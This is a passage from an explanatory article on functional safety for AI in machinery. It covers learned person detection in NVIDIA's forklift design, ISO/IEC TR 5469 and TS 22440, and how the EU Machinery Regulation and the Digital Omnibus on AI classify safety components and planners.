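Once 5 percent of the misses are shared, improving the second sensor hardly helps. Even if it caught every miss that isn't shared, the total would fall only from 0.51 to 0.50. The designer gains more by using a different kind of sensor in a different place.

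The table also assumes that both sensors are always active, but NVIDIA's design for loading trailers deliberately breaks this assumption. Cameras on the walls cover the loading area, and a neural network tracks people in their images. While the forklift is inside the trailer and the network detects nobody in the area, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions so that it can work at full speed. If the network detects someone walking in, the system reactivates the onboard functions. If it misses that person, those functions stay muted, so the onboard sensors don't protect the person either.

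NVIDIA has added a monitor that checks the network's input. If a light goes out or steam covers a camera, the monitor raises an alert and the onboard functions come back on. This helps when the image is bad, but not when the image is clear and the network overlooks somebody.

Another part of the design forwards a detection only if its confidence exceeds a high threshold, which reduces false alarms but also discards uncertain detections of real people. Developers can change the threshold, and a low one would be safer for detecting people entering the area. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the design as a safety concept, but a warehouse that uses it still has to measure the miss rate with its own cameras, lighting and staff.

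### Classifying AI by its role

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, addresses what changes in functional safety when AI is involved. It distinguishes three uses of AI by their relation to the safety function:

| Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|
| It works inside a safety function | person detection that triggers Digit's stop |
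| It controls equipment that safety functions without AI protect | a language model that plans for an arm with a certified laser scanner |
| It helps people design safety functions | the language model with which Huang and colleagues interpreted ISO 13849-1 |

The split between planner and safety functions belongs in the second row. A robot can appear in several rows. Digit, for example, may have a planner in the second and a person detector in the first. A model can also move between rows without changes to its code. ER 2 is in the second row while it only chooses tasks, but it moves to the first if a builder removes the laser scanner and relies on ER 2 to stop the robot for people.

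TR 5469 describes risks and available methods. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements for products, although NVIDIA lists it among the "rigorous standards" that Digit's software is to meet.

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the series also addresses how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system and covers machine learning in detail. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024 and closed the comment period for a committee draft of the examples on 11 April 2026. NVIDIA, which helps lead the work, still called the specification "upcoming" that June. Until it is published, an assessor who examines a learned detector has to justify many of the criteria case by case.

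### The EU Machinery Regulation

In Europe, the role of the AI will also affect who must assess the machine. The new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Annex I lists higher-risk products in two parts. A notified body, which is an independent, approved assessor, must take part in assessing products in Part A. Manufacturers may declare conformity themselves for products in Part B if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the EU's expert group on machinery.

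Most of the six categories in Part A are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The fifth, in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, covers safety components that ensure safety functions through machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The sixth covers machinery with such a system built in. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) allows a safety component to consist of software but requires it to be on the market independently. A person detector sold to robot makers would therefore fall into the fifth category, while Digit would fall into the sixth if Agility built the detector into it.

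Both categories depend on the word "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning after it is sold clearly qualifies. Most developers freeze a safety network before selling it, and the text is ambiguous about whether a frozen network qualifies.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, expects the rule to cover most machine learning, including frozen networks, arguing that the network evolved during training and that the results appear during operation. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* adds that a system's ability to respond flexibly is what matters, whenever the learning took place. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from a broad rule, but its reading fits the purpose of Part A. The Regulation reserves that part for products with serious potential risks where, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Both conditions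 describe a frozen person detector quite well.

Wording elsewhere in the Regulation favours a narrower reading. Annex III, as quoted by IBF Solutions, requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior during its lifecycle, and a frozen network does not evolve after the sale. The EU's official guide to the Regulation could settle the question, but it was still being drafted in April 2026. A manufacturer that plans to sell a learned detector in 2027 would be prudent to book a notified body.

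A planner outside the safety functions does not fall under either category, even if it learns continuously, because it does not ensure a safety function. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. The test is therefore what the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on:

- If a certified scanner stops the robot and the planner only chooses tasks, the planner is outside.
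- If the assessment counts on the planner to stop for people, the planner is inside.
- If the assessment accepts a knife on the bench because the planner has instructions to refuse knives, that refusal is a protective measure, and the planner is probably inside as well.

The third case is the easiest to overlook. People's safety depends on the planner's answer even though the planner isn't connected to a brake. A fixed list of bounded actions without `pick_up(knife)` would keep the planner out of the category.

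Changing a planner can have legal consequences even if the planner is outside the categories. The Regulation counts a digital change made after the sale as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs, for example, new guards that require changes to its safety controls. Replacing a planner that moves closed boxes with one that also cuts them open could meet this definition.

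The general requirements apply in any case. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against corruption. If the machine has self-evolving behavior, they must also log its safety-relevant decisions and make sure people can intervene.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer of a robot with learned person detection might have had to prove the same things twice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, estimates the saving for a typical smaller company at up to €600,000 in the first year.

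The omnibus moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so only a few of the Act's articles still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. It also requires the European Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, quality management and monitoring after sale. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For person detection, the rules on data may matter most, since a network trained on pictures of standing adults may well miss someone who is crouching.

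The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also redefined "safety component" in the AI Act, and the new definition treats planners differently from the way the Machinery Regulation does. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance, which seems to describe most planners. Under the next paragraph of the law, however, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

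For a planner that sends commands to a certified arm, the exclusion should hold as long as the arm's safety functions cover everything the planner could do wrong. The exclusion is much less certain for a household planner that might heat a sealed jar, because no other part of the robot prevents the harm. Even then, the planner would count as high-risk under this route only if the product also needed a third-party assessment.

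Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers may face a gap of up to 18 months in which a notified body must examine self-evolving safety components but the new AI requirements do not yet apply. Until they do, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. In August 2026, EUROGIP noted that the Machinery Regulation had no harmonised standards of its own for AI, though its essential requirements apply in full. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science in the meantime. Agility plans to begin general sales of Digit 5 during this gap. If it sells the robot in Europe and frozen networks count as self-evolving, a notified body will have to decide whether Digit detects people reliably enough, even though the EU will not have finished writing the requirements for such detectors.
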